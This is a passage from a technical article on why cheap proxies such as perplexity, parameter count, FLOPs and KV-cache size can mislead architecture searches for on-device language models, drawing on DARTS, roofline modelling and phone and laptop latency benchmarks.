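| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | Rises towards 1 |

The result of selection depends on whether the error or the goal has the heavier tail. A high overall correlation gives little protection. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical example of the third case, measure and goal have a correlation above 0.9999 across all candidates. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal first rises, then drops sharply, and ends where it would be with no selection. For errors of this kind, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the candidates, where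 r is the correlation between measure and goal. This is about half of the candidates when r is 0.9 and 14 per cent when r is 0.99. By this rule, keeping only the top 1 per cent would require an r of about 0.99995.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches a similar result for the reward models used to train chatbots. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, selecting for ever-higher scores eventually does no better on the goal, on average, than choosing candidates at random. If the error has light enough tails and the goal has no upper limit, the gains continue without end. Both proofs assume the error is independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that doing so changes little as long as the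 tails are light.

None of these limits applies literally to an architecture search, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent and perplexity cannot fall below 1. They still give a designer a reason to look closely at any candidate whose proxy score is much better than the others.

### The skip-connection collapse

In a well-documented case from differentiable architecture search (DARTS), a proxy kept improving while the chosen designs got worse. Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang published the method in 2019.

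DARTS trains a single large network instead of training candidates one by one. Each connection in this network computes a weighted blend of all the permitted operations, such as convolutions and skip connections. A skip connection passes its input on unchanged and has no weights of its own. Gradient descent alternates between adjusting the network's ordinary weights on training data and adjusting the blending weights on validation data. At the end, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest blending weights, deletes the others, and trains the resulting network from scratch. The whole search takes about as much compute as training one network. It uses the validation error of the blended network as a proxy for its target, the test error of the final network.

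Other groups soon reported that DARTS sometimes did no better than random search. To find out why, Zela, Elsken and colleagues ran it on several smaller search spaces in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019). Three of these, S1 to S3, were subsets of the original space and should have been easier to search. In S2, every connection could be either a convolution or a skip connection. In a fourth space, S4, the options were a convolution or random noise, and the search should never choose the noise.

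DARTS filled almost every connection in S1 to S3 with skip connections. In S4 it chose noise for five of the eight operations. The blended network's validation error converged in every case.

In another search space, S5, Zela and colleagues had trained all 81 possible designs beforehand, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to it, but after about 40 passes through the data it moved towards worse designs. An engineer watching the validation error, which was the search's own objective, would not have noticed the decline.

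Zela and colleagues connect the damage to the deletion step. Late in the search, the blending weights had settled at a sharp minimum, where a small change in them raises the loss steeply. Deleting all but the strongest operations is a large change, so the final network could be much worse than the blend. They measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. Across 24 designs from S1, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.87 with test error.

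They then made DARTS stop once the sharpness had risen by more than a third within five passes, and return the earlier design. On CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification test, the average test error over three runs fell in all four spaces:

| Search space | Standard DARTS | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 4.66% | 3.05% |
| S2 | 4.42% | 3.41% |
| S3 | 4.12% | 3.71% |
| S4 | 6.95% | 4.17% |

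In an experiment by Zela and colleagues on estimating depth from pairs of images, the proxy and the target moved in opposite directions. They ran the search at six strengths of data augmentation, which distorts the training images to discourage overfitting. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the blended network's error (the proxy) rose from 4.49 to 7.45, while the final network's test error (the target) fell from 3.83 to 2.33. Kendall's tau between the two is −0.6, so the proxy ranked 12 of the 15 pairs of runs in the wrong order. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the proxy, because stronger augmentation makes the blended network's task harder but doesn't change the final training.

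Later work confirmed the collapse but disagreed about its cause. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *DARTS-*, argue that skip connections have an unfair advantage during the search, since they can recover from a low blending weight and come to dominate. They add a separate skip connection to supply that benefit, so that none of the candidate operations has this advantage over the others. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) describes searches in which the sharpness measure grew without a collapse, so stopping the search when it grows can reject good designs. *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) changed the search objective. On the S2 space, the new objective led to no skip connections, while DARTS with a deeper search network chose them for up to 16 of 16 operations.

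DARTS did work well on the problem for which Liu and colleagues developed it. On the full search space with CIFAR-10, its average error was 2.91 per cent, against 2.95 per cent for Zela and colleagues' more robust version, so checking the proxy on that problem would not have revealed a weakness. When Zela and colleagues switched to the harder CIFAR-100, the error was 20.6 per cent for DARTS and 18.0 per cent for their version.

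### Noise and systematic error

The errors in DARTS favoured the same operation each time, so repeating the search would not have corrected them. Averaging can reduce random errors. If a proxy has an r of 0.59 and all of its error is noise, averaging four independent runs per candidate raises r to 0.83, and averaging 16 raises it to 0.95. If the error is systematic, r stays at 0.59 however many runs the engineer averages.

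The kind of error a given proxy has and the size of r both depend on the particular designs, tasks and devices, so theory can't determine them. Even a measured r can understate how well the proxy predicts a model's real ability, because noise in the task scores lowers r.

Perplexity probably has both kinds of error. Training the same design several times with different seeds would show how much of the error is noise. Cache size has no noise, since the formula gives the same number every time. If a design with a smaller cache is still slower after careful, repeated timing, the cause must be how the device runs the model.

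## Why a smaller cache need not mean lower latency

To generate a token, a processor fetches the model's weights and the cached keys and values from memory, then does arithmetic with them. On a phone, the cache is often a small part of what the processor fetches, so shrinking it may save little time even on ideal hardware. Real devices add delays that depend on the layer type and the software, which cache size doesn't measure.

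### The roofline model

Engineers often estimate running time with the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009. It assumes that a processor can move data and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the total:

time = max(operations / peak compute, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Peak compute is the largest number of operations the processor can do per second. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can move to or from main memory per second.

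*Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models on small devices. One of its examples is a device that can do 10 trillion operations per second and move 50 GB of data per second. Suppose it runs a model with 1.2 billion parameters, compressed to 4.5 bits per weight (4 bits for the weight and half a bit for its share of a scaling factor). The weights take up 0.675 GB, so reading them once takes 13.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, about 2.4 billion operations, takes only 0.24 milliseconds. During decode, the arithmetic units are therefore idle nearly all the time, waiting for data.

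Unlike decoding, prefill spends more time on arithmetic than on reading the weights. Processing a 4,096-token prompt takes about a second of arithmetic but requires reading the weights only once.

### A worked example of decode

Suppose a 1.2-billion-parameter model has 16 attention layers and we replace 10 of them with layers that store almost nothing, leaving 6, as in LFM2-1.2B. Each attention layer has 8 KV heads of size 64 and stores 2,048 bytes per token, so the cache shrinks by 62.5 per cent at any context length. To isolate the effect of the cache, we assume the weights stay at 0.675 GB.

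For each new token, the processor reads the weights once and the whole cache of every request it is serving:

bytes per decode step = weights + requests × context length × cache per token

| Requests and context | Weights | Cache, 16 attention layers | Cache, 6 attention layers | Fall in total bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request, 1,024 tokens | 675 MB | 34 MB | 13 MB | 3% |
| 1 request, 4,096 tokens | 675 MB | 134 MB | 50 MB | 10% |
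| 1 request, 32,768 tokens | 675 MB | 1,074 MB | 403 MB | 38% |
| 64 requests, 4,096 tokens each | 675 MB | 8,590 MB | 3,221 MB | 58% |

The percentage reduction in total bytes equals the percentage reduction in the cache multiplied by the cache's share of the total. For one request at 4,096 tokens, that share is 17 per cent, so cutting the cache by 62.5 per cent reduces total bytes by only 10 per cent. On the example device, the time per token drops from 16.2 to 14.5 milliseconds. In the 16-layer design, the cache is smaller than the weights until the context reaches about 20,600 tokens.

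A server can read the weights once for 64 requests, but it has to read a separate cache for each one, so the cache makes up 93 per cent of the bytes it reads. Cache size therefore predicts decode speed well on a busy server but poorly on a phone with short prompts.

*Making LLMs faster without sacrificing accuracy*, an article about a search for efficient designs, compares models on an H200, a data-centre GPU, with 128 requests at a time and 4,096 input tokens each. Surefire-1B, one of the designs the search found, has nine query heads per KV head, while Llama-3.2-1B has four. Surefire-1B's throughput was 21 per cent higher than Llama-3.2-1B's in one serving program and 47 per cent higher in another, with slightly better task accuracy. The two models also differ in width and in the size of their feed-forward layers, so the smaller cache explains only part of the gain.

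The byte count can also understate how long attention takes. In Liquid AI's phone test, LFM2-1.2B generated 69.8 tokens per second after a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and 55.5 after one of about 4,000. The time per token rose by 26 per cent, although the byte count rose by only about 5 per cent and the arithmetic by about 6 per cent. The software probably processes the cache much less efficiently than the weights, though the phone may also have slowed as it warmed up. If the software is the cause, removing attention layers saves more time on that phone than the table suggests.

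### Layers that share a cache

A designer can also keep all the attention layers and have some of them share a cache, as STAR's search could. Brandon, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Transformer Key-Value Cache Size with Cross-Layer Attention*, had one layer compute and store keys and values and the next layer reuse them, which halves the cache.

Sharing a cache between layers reduces storage but hardly reduces how much the processor has to read. Each layer still has its own queries and has to compare them with all the stored keys. The layers share "the memory content, not the entire attention computation", according to the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). A processor could avoid reading the cache a second time only by keeping it in fast on-chip memory between the two layers. In the worked example, one layer's cache at 4,096 tokens would fill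 all 8 MB of that memory on a recent phone's AI processor, leaving no room for weights. Brandon and colleagues therefore expect each layer to read the shared cache from main memory again, and conclude that sharing has no direct effect on how long attention takes during decode. Sharing can help indirectly by letting a server fit more requests into memory at once.

Suppose the 16 attention layers of the worked example shared six caches. The cache would again shrink by 62.5 per cent, but all 16 layers would still read a cache for every token. The only bytes saved would be the key and value weights that ten of the layers no longer need. At 4,096 tokens, that saves about 1.5 per cent of the bytes read, compared with 10 per cent when those ten layers are removed.

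Two of the billion-parameter models that Brandon and colleagues trained show how this could mislead a search. Both store 5,120 bytes per token. The first has heads of size 64 and a perplexity of 13.81. The second has heads of size 128, shares each cache between two layers, and has a perplexity of 13.60. A search on perplexity and cache size would choose the second, because its perplexity is lower and its cache is the same size. Yet at each decode step the second model reads 10,240 bytes for every token in context, twice as many as the first.

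The part of STAR's cache reduction that Thomas and colleagues achieved through sharing would therefore have saved memory but almost no decode time.

The memory saving can still be worth having. In Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a model small enough for phones, the last 20 of 35 layers reuse keys and values from earlier ones. Raschka estimates in *kv sharing* that this saves about 2.7 GB at a context of 128,000 tokens.

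### The cost of the replacement layers

In LFM2-1.2B, the layers that replace attention have more weights than attention layers, whereas the worked example assumed the same number. By Sun and colleagues' formula, an attention layer with four query heads per KV head has 2.5 × d² weights, where d is the model's width (2,048 here). LFM2's gated convolution expands its input to three times the width and later projects the result back, which takes 4 × d² weights.

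Swapping ten layers therefore adds about 63 million weights, or 35 MB to read for every token. At 1,024 tokens, the smaller cache saves only 21 MB. Unless the designer removes weights elsewhere, the design with the smaller cache reads more bytes per token until the context passes about 1,700 tokens. Liquid AI's search avoided this problem by using fixed parameter budgets, but a search based on cache size alone wouldn't account for the added weights.

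Recurrent layers also have to move their state. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid with 8 attention layers and 24 layers of a recurrence called Gated DeltaNet. The recurrent state takes up 53 MB at any text length, and the processor reads and rewrites all of it for each token, moving about 105 MB. Attention layers read their whole cache for each token but add only one entry to it. If the 24 recurrent layers were attention layers of the same shape as the other 8, they would read less than 105 MB per token until the context reached about 1,070 tokens. Both amounts are small next to the 2.9 GB of weights that the phone reads for each token.

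Another difference, which adds more latency, appears between requests. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that reads a phone's screen and chooses the next tap, so each prompt begins with the same instructions as the last. With attention, the software can cut the old cache back to the part that the two prompts share. It can't do this with a recurrent state, which has already blended in everything that followed, so it has to return to a copy saved before the prompts diverged and reprocess the shared tokens after that point. The standard version of llama.cpp saved its copies in unhelpful places for this task, so the phone reprocessed 111 shared tokens per request on average, which took about 140 milliseconds of a two-second step.

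### Operators without fast kernels

Many phones and laptops have a neural processing unit (NPU), which is built for the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. An NPU can run a layer only if the software includes a kernel for that layer. Chen and colleagues found that Qualcomm's runtime, QAIRT, didn't support Qwen3.5-4B's recurrent layers. Another runtime, MNN, ran those layers on the CPU even when the rest of the model ran on the NPU. Running on the CPU can be much slower. An agent step with a text prompt took about 2 seconds on the NPU with llama.cpp, and 11 to 12 seconds on the CPU.

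A layer can be slow even when a kernel exists for it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs*, timed the layers of Qwen3.5-2B on the Ascend 310P, an NPU made by Huawei. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens, a Gated DeltaNet layer stores 1 MB, compared with 8 MB for an attention layer, and does 8.7 times fewer multiplications. Yet it took three times as long in prefill. It used only 0.4 per cent of the capacity of the NPU's matrix unit, compared with 29 per cent for attention, and spent most of its time moving intermediate results in and out of main memory. Ranking the two layers by cache size or operation count would therefore have given the wrong order for prefill latency.

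In *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced a similar problem on Qualcomm's Hexagon NPUs to the way the chip multiplies matrices. The matrix unit needs one of its two inputs transposed. Software can transpose ordinary weights in advance because they never change. But Gated DeltaNet multiplies pairs of temporary results, so a slower vector unit has to transpose one of them each time while the matrix unit sits idle. On 1,024-token prompts, the NPUs ran full attention 2.7 to 6.4 times as fast as the GPUs on the same chips, but ran Gated DeltaNet at only 0.3 to 0.7 times the GPUs' speed.

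On an Intel laptop NPU, *XAMBA* (2025) found that two simple operations, the activation functions Swish and Softplus, took up most of Mamba's running time because the chip computed them one after another on a general-purpose signal processor.

Attention includes a slow step, softmax, which turns query-key scores into weights and needs an exponential for every score. Hexagon's vector unit has no instruction for exponentials, so it approximates each one with multiplications and additions. In Yang and colleagues' measurements with 1,024 tokens, softmax took 1.87 of the attention kernel's 2.76 milliseconds, and the matrix multiplications took 0.28.

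Two attention layers with equal caches can run at different speeds. The cache formula multiplies the number of KV heads by their size, so 8 heads of size 64 need as much storage as 2 heads of size 256. But the Qualcomm runtime that Yang and colleagues tested, GenieX, sent decode attention to the vector unit when the head size was below 192 and could use the matrix unit only for larger heads. Partly for this reason, the CPU generated tokens faster than the NPU for a model with small heads (60.5 against 39.9 per second), while the NPU was faster for Gemma 4 E2B, which has heads of size 512 (24.3 against 10.4).

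Better software can remove much of a layer's disadvantage. Under llama.cpp, the hybrid model Qwen3.5-4B took 1.43 times as long per text step as Qwen3-VL-4B, a full-attention model of similar size. Chen and colleagues then wrote faster kernels, saved the recurrent state at more useful points, and made it practical to draft several tokens at once. With their software, the ratio fell to 1.01, and the hybrid was 8 per cent faster than the attention model on steps with a screenshot. The models differ in more than their layers, but neither design changed between the two comparisons. A search that timed both models under the older software would have rejected the hybrid, so measured latency can also mislead a designer if the kernels are about to improve.

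### Prefill and decode favour different designs

Cache size says little about prefill even when every kernel works well. Sun and colleagues derive an equation for each phase for a Transformer that serves one request at a time:

prefill time = L × S_in × d² × (4 + 4/g + 6r) / peak compute

decode time = L × S_out × [d² × (2 + 2/g + 3r) × b_w + 2 × S × d × b_kv / g] / memory bandwidth

Here L is the number of layers, S_in and S_out are the numbers of prompt and output tokens, and S is the average context length during decode. The model has width d, each KV head serves g query heads, and the feed-forward layers are r times as wide as the model. Each weight takes b_w bytes and each cached number takes b_kv bytes.

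In the decode equation, the first term in the square brackets is the weights and the second is the cache. The prefill equation has no cache term and omits the arithmetic for comparing the prompt's tokens with one another, which is small for short prompts but grows with the square of their length. Sun and colleagues count 4 × S_in² × d operations per attention layer for these comparisons. In the worked example with a 4,096-token prompt, removing ten attention layers would cut prefill arithmetic by about 11 per cent by eliminating their comparisons. Sharing caches would save none of this arithmetic, because every layer still makes all the comparisons.

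Sun and colleagues planned for a self-driving car, where a request has 1,024 tokens of input and 16 of output. On the example device, the 1.2-billion-parameter model would take nearly half a second to process such a request, split about equally between prefill and decode. Reading 62.5 per cent less cache would save 7 milliseconds of that.

Their search combined these latency estimates with a formula that predicts a design's loss. They expect the latency estimates to be off by 10 to 20 per cent on real systems. They fitted the formula to 170 models they had trained on 10 billion tokens each. The best designs were all mixture-of-experts models, and the best number of experts (feed-forward sub-networks) depended on the phase.

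During decode, each token uses a fixed number of experts, so adding more increases capacity without increasing the bytes read. Designs optimised for decode therefore had as many experts as the search allowed. In prefill, the tokens of a prompt spread out over many experts, and the device loads each one for only a few tokens. Designs optimised for prefill had fewer experts, and designs that balanced the two phases typically had about eight. Sun and colleagues also recommend narrower feed-forward layers for work with long prompts and wider ones for work with long outputs.

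A search on cache size would not detect any of this, because experts store no keys or values. A design with 2 experts and one with 16 can have identical caches.

### What else takes up memory

Peak memory includes the weights, the cache, each layer's temporary results, any recurrent state, and whatever memory the runtime itself uses.

The size of a model's weights depends heavily on the software that runs it. Yang and colleagues report that the language part of Gemma 4 E2B takes up 2.7 GB in GenieX's 4-bit format and 7.9 GB in the 8-bit format of a runtime for another chip. Across the six models they tested, the caches at a context of 16,000 tokens ranged from 0.1 to 2.7 GB. Changing the number format of this one model therefore changed memory use by about twice as much as going from the smallest cache to the largest.

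Temporary results can also be larger than the cache. With 32 query heads and a 4,096-token prompt, one attention layer computes 32 × 4,096 × 4,096 scores. Storing them all at 16 bits would take 1.07 GB, eight times the cache of the 16-layer design. Kernels such as FlashAttention avoid this by computing the scores in small blocks. A runtime can also process the prompt in batches of 512 tokens, which would reduce the space for scores to 134 MB. Since the software can reuse the same buffer for each layer, the peak depends on the largest layer, not on the number of layers. Going from 16 attention layers to 6 would shrink the cache but not this buffer.

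Hybrid models may also need several copies of their recurrent state. For Qwen3.5-4B, Chen and colleagues allowed up to eight saved copies of about 53 MB each, so later requests could reuse earlier work. Drafting several tokens at once required another 211 MB, because the software has to restore an earlier state whenever the model rejects a draft. The attention cache for one of their typical text prompts takes only 21 MB.

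## Device tests of size, computation and cache as predictors of speed

Missing kernels, slow operators and recurrent states can each make a design's size, computation or cache a misleading predictor of its speed. To find out how often this puts two designs in the wrong order, researchers have to time many designs on a real device and compare their ranking by speed with their ranking by each measure.

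### Parameters and FLOPs across 100 designs

Meta has done this for phones. Huang, Fedorov and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-Flash*, timed 100 language-model designs on the CPU of a Samsung Galaxy S25, with 2,000 tokens of text. The designs came from a search space in which models have 10 to 16 layers and vary in width, in the size of their feed-forward layers, and in which layers use attention. Kendall's tau between each count and the measured latency per token was as follows:

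| Count | Tau, prefill | Tau, decode | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.40 | 0.40 | 70% in both phases |
| FLOPs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 73% in prefill, 78% in decode |

Parameter count is therefore closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. Its tau of 0.40 matches that of the weaker proxy in the section on theory, where a thousand proxy scores were about as useful as 22 direct measurements. Timing 22 designs on the phone doesn't take long, because they don't need to be trained first. Huang and colleagues describe latency as "essentially free to evaluate" compared with quality. This makes proxies for speed harder to justify than proxies for task scores.

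Measurement noise probably explains little of the disagreement. For their search, Huang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 800 phone timings, using details of each design such as depth, width and attention pattern. The model predicted latency with a cross-validated R² of 0.97, so latency was quite predictable from these details, though not from a single total.

A model's total parameter count does not show how those parameters are distributed. Huang and colleagues found that, at a fixed parameter count, deeper models generally had higher latency than shallow, wide ones. Meta's models have a vocabulary of about 202,000 tokens, so at a width of 1,024 the vocabulary table alone has about 207 million parameters, more than half the total in Meta's smallest finished model, MobileLLM-Flash-350M. But during prefill, the phone looks up only one row of the table for each prompt token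 and uses the whole table once, to predict the first output token.

FLOP counts include the work of comparing tokens with one another, which may be why they did better. But they include only the necessary arithmetic, and software can do more than that. In ExecuTorch, the runtime Meta used, a sliding attention window can't be shorter than the chunks in which the phone processes the prompt. The fastest chunk size was 1,024 tokens, so with a 2,000-token prompt the window saved work only in the second chunk. ExecuTorch also computed scores for every pair of tokens in these layers, including the half that ordinary attention skips because a token can't attend to later ones. As a result, the first token took longer to appear than with full attention, although a sliding window needs less arithmetic in theory.

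A model can be ranked by its parameter or FLOP count even if the runtime on the device can't run it. Huang and colleagues left Nemotron-Flash-1B, a rival model, out of their timings because ExecuTorch doesn't support its custom layers.

### Cache size and the Granite models

Direct tests of cache size are rarer than tests of parameters and FLOPs, and Huang and colleagues didn't include it among their counts. Liquid AI's speed tables for LFM2 provide a natural experiment, because they include three pairs of IBM's Granite models. Each pair has one model with only attention layers and one hybrid of Mamba2 (a recurrent layer) and attention, at a similar size. Liquid AI ran all six with the same software, llama.cpp, on a Galaxy S25 and on a laptop with an AMD Ryzen processor. These are the decode speeds in tokens per second:

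| Model | Phone, 1K context | Phone, 4K | Laptop, 1K | Laptop, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M, attention only | 132.9 | 70.7 | 225.0 | 166.2 |
| 350M, hybrid | 150.7 | 119.3 | 134.7 | 123.2 |
| 1B, attention only | 41.3 | 25.0 | 64.5 | 43.6 |
| 1B, hybrid | 46.1 | 44.1 | 59.6 | 57.1 |
| Micro (3B), attention only | 20.2 | 12.1 | 36.7 | 28.9 |
| Micro (3B), hybrid | 24.9 | 23.5 | 34.7 | 33.8 |

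On the phone, the hybrid was faster in all six comparisons. On the laptop, it was faster in only two, both at the longer context, and the 350M hybrid was slower at both context lengths.

The model card for IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-1B-Base* (2025) gives the layouts of the two smaller pairs. The 350M attention model has 28 attention layers, and its hybrid has 4 attention layers and 28 Mamba2 layers. Both models use 4 KV heads of size 64 in each attention layer. At 16 bits per number, the attention model therefore caches 28,672 bytes per token and the hybrid caches 4,096.

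The hybrid also has a fixed-size state. Each Mamba2 layer has 48 heads, and each head stores 32 × 128 numbers. Over 28 layers, this takes about 22 MB if the numbers are stored at 32 bits. The short convolutions in these layers add less than 1 MB. In total, the two caches are almost equal at 1,024 tokens, with 29 MB for the attention model and 27 MB for the hybrid. At 4,096 tokens, they are 117 MB and 39 MB.

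The total number of bytes the processor moves doesn't predict the measured speeds either. With weights at 4.5 bits each and a recurrent state that is both read and rewritten, the processor moves about 226 MB per token for the attention model and 240 MB for the hybrid at a context of 1,024 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, it moves about 314 and 253 MB. By this count, the hybrid should be 6 per cent slower at the shorter context and 24 per cent faster at the longer one. In the tests, it was 13 and 69 per cent faster on the phone, but 40 and 26 per cent slower on the laptop.

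Cache size, parameters, FLOPs and bytes moved are the same on the phone and the laptop. Even a better formula based only on these measures would rank the two models in the same order on both devices, and that order would be wrong on at least one of them.

With the 350M attention model, the laptop generated tokens 1.7 times as fast as the phone, but with the hybrid at the shorter context, it was slower than the phone. The most likely reason is the software. IBM's documentation offers the attention-only models as an alternative where Mamba2 support is "not yet optimized", and gives llama.cpp as an example. According to the conversion notes for *granite-4.0-h-350m*, version 0.14 of LiteRT-LM, Google's runtime for phones, could not run the 350M hybrid because it had no way to handle Mamba2's state. Better kernels alone could change which model is faster on the laptop.

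The models in each pair differ in more than their caches. The 350M hybrid is narrower than its partner (768 against 1,024) and has more layers. Liquid AI reports one figure per test with no measure of spread, so small gaps such as 34.7 against 36.7 could be noise. The gap between the 350M models on the laptop is too large for noise to be a plausible explanation.

Cache size was much better at predicting how much a model slows down as the text gets longer. As context grew from 1K to 4K tokens, the 350M attention model slowed by 6.6 milliseconds per token on the phone, and the hybrid by 1.7. On the laptop, they slowed by 1.6 and 0.7 milliseconds. The hybrid slowed down less in all three pairs on both devices. The 350M hybrid was still slower on the laptop at 4K because it started 3 milliseconds behind. If both trends stayed linear, it would overtake the attention model at about 11,000 tokens.

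### The same phone with different software

Even this relationship between cache size and slowdown depends on the runtime. Huang and colleagues timed their finished models against LFM2 on a Galaxy S25 using ExecuTorch. All six models have 8 KV heads of size 64 in each attention layer, so the number of attention layers determines how fast each model's cache grows.

| Model | Attention layers | Tokens/s, 1K context | Tokens/s, 4K | Extra time per token at 4K |
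|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-350M | 6 | 147.5 | 63.6 | 8.9 ms |
| MobileLLM-Flash-350M | 7 | 165.6 | 95.6 | 4.4 ms |
| LFM2-700M | 6 | 86.3 | 44.4 | 11.0 ms |
| MobileLLM-Flash-650M | 8 | 96.6 | 60.7 | 6.1 ms |
| LFM2-1.2B | 6 | 61.1 | 29.1 | 18.0 ms |
| MobileLLM-Flash-1.4B | 16 | 60.5 | 34.0 | 12.9 ms |

In every pair, the model with the larger cache slowed down less and was faster at 4K. This held even in the last pair, where MobileLLM-Flash-1.4B stores 2.7 times as much per token as LFM2-1.2B. A search that ranked these six designs by cache size, smallest first, would have placed the slower model higher in each pair.

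Liquid AI tested the same three LFM2 models on the same type of phone, but with llama.cpp, and the longer context added only 1.8, 2.9 and 3.7 milliseconds per token. That is about a fifth to a quarter of the increase with ExecuTorch. Both companies used 4-bit weights and ran the models on the phone's CPU. The tests may have differed in other settings, such as the number of threads and the precision of the cache, but the models' designs were identical.

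These timings are noisy. MobileLLM-Flash-1.4B has the same layers as the larger model that Meta derived it from, and differs mainly in using one vocabulary table for both input and output. A longer context should therefore slow both models by the same amount, but it added 12.9 milliseconds per token to one and 17.4 to the other. A 4.5-millisecond error could explain the gap between the two largest models in the table, but is unlikely to explain why LFM2 slowed down more in all three pairs despite having fewer attention layers. Meta also tested its competitor's models in the runtime for which it had designed its own.

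### Where cheap counts do well

Parameter count predicts relative speed well across different sizes of one design. LFM2-2.6B has about 7.4 times as many parameters as LFM2-350M, and it took 5.7 times as long to generate a token in Liquid AI's phone test with the shorter context. Parameter count alone was therefore enough to tell which of the two was faster.

Results with large models on servers fit the expectation that a smaller cache increases speed when a GPU handles many requests at once. *Nemotron-H* (2025) compares hybrids of Mamba and attention with Transformers on H100 GPUs, with as many simultaneous requests as possible. The hybrid with 56 billion parameters generated 2.4 times as many tokens per second per GPU as Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, which have 25 to 29 per cent more parameters. If speed were inversely proportional to size, size would account for a factor of about 1.3,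 leaving a factor of about 1.9 for the smaller number of attention layers and any other differences.

The software probably put the hybrid at a disadvantage in this test, because the hybrid ran on an initial implementation while the Transformers ran on vLLM, a widely used serving program. A compressed version with 47 billion parameters raised the advantage from 2.4 to 2.9 times, an increase of 21 per cent, compared with the 19 per cent that the reduction in parameters alone would predict. Within this family, parameter count was a good guide to speed on a busy server. The effect of the cache is harder to isolate, because no two models in the comparison differ only in their cache.

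Roofline estimates, which also take the device into account, may predict speed better than a single count such as parameters or FLOPs. Sun and colleagues used them to evaluate more than 50,000 designs in about 20 minutes for Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cars. They then timed the most promising designs on real hardware and report a "strong correlation" with the predictions. They give no coefficient, so it's hard to compare the roofline model with Meta's results for those counts.

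In their tests, storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 gave a notably smaller speedup than the estimate of up to twofold for a memory-limited model. They attribute the shortfall to time spent converting between number formats, and to operations such as softmax that still ran at the higher precision. A designer could add these overheads to a roofline model, but would first have to measure them.

### Timing on one device to predict another

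Measured latency can be a proxy too, if it comes from a different device than the one people will use. The best evidence on this comes from image classifiers, whose designers encountered the limits of FLOP counts before language model designers did. In *One Proxy Device Is Enough for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021) cite MnasNet, an early search for phone-sized classifiers, for the observation that FLOPs may not reflect real latency. They investigated whether one device could stand in for many.

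Lu and colleagues timed 10,000 image networks on four tablets, including a low-end one. Spearman's correlation between the latency rankings was above 0.98 for every pair of tablets. It was 0.78 between one of the tablets, a Galaxy Tab S5e, and a desktop processor, and 0.72 between that tablet and a data-centre GPU. If latencies are roughly normally distributed, any two tablets rank at least 94 per cent of pairs of networks in the same order, while the Galaxy Tab agrees with the desktop processor on about 79 per cent and with the GPU on about 76 per cent. Timing on the wrong kind of device therefore predicted speed about as well as FLOPs did in Meta's test, although the two studies used very different networks. The designs that Lu and colleagues found by searching on the desktop processor or the GPU were far from the best available on the tablet.

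The roofline model explains why latency rankings often carry over from one device to another. If memory bandwidth limits every design on both devices, each latency is the number of bytes moved divided by the device's bandwidth, so switching devices multiplies every latency by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. The same is true if arithmetic limits every design on both devices. Arithmetic limited most of the networks on the tablets. Rankings can change when memory limits some designs and arithmetic limits others.

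By this argument, rankings of language models by decode speed should transfer well between devices, because memory limits decode on most of them. But the argument assumes that software uses the same share of each device's capacity for every type of layer, and the Granite hybrids are a counterexample.

Liquid AI's tables allow a wider test because they cover 20 models on both the phone and the laptop. At the shorter context, 183 of the 190 model pairs have the same order for decode speed on both devices, a tau of 0.93. The other seven pairs each consist of a hybrid and an attention-only model, and five of them include a Granite hybrid. At the longer context, eight pairs differ in order between the devices, and three of those consist of two attention-only models.

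Tau is high partly because the models range from 350 million to more than 8 billion parameters, which makes most pairs easy to order. A search has to choose between close competitors, such as the three 350M models. At the shorter context, two of the three pairs among these models had a different speed order on the phone than on the laptop.

Meta's check on a second phone has the same weakness. Huang and colleagues measured the time to first token for six models on a Galaxy S25 and an iPhone 17, and the models ranked in the same order on both. But the models come in three distinct sizes, and ranking them by the sizes in their names also puts 13 of the 14 untied pairs in the right order. The result is consistent with what Lu and colleagues found for tablets, but it is weak evidence about designs of similar size. Huang and colleagues expect the best designs for a phone's CPU to differ from those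 for an accelerator such as Apple's Neural Engine.

Lu and colleagues suggest a quick way to check whether a latency ranking from one device holds on another. An engineer times 30 to 50 designs on the new device and compares their order with the order on the old one. If Spearman's correlation is about 0.9 or higher, the engineer reuses the earlier search results. If it's lower, the engineer uses the new timings to correct the old latency model and searches again. Lu and colleagues assume about 20 seconds per measurement for image networks. At that rate, timing 50 designs takes about 17 minutes, while timing the roughly 10,000 candidates in a typical search would take more than two days.

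## Controlled comparisons of perplexity and task scores

Meta timed designs on a phone in its search but judged their quality by loss. To find out what such a search misses, researchers train different designs on the same data for the same number of tokens, then compare their perplexities with their task scores.

### How an average can hide a weakness

Because perplexity weights all tokens equally, a model can do badly on the few that a task depends on and still have a low perplexity. If a share *f* of tokens require a model to recall a detail from earlier in the text, its loss is

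loss = f × loss on recall tokens + (1 − f) × loss on other tokens

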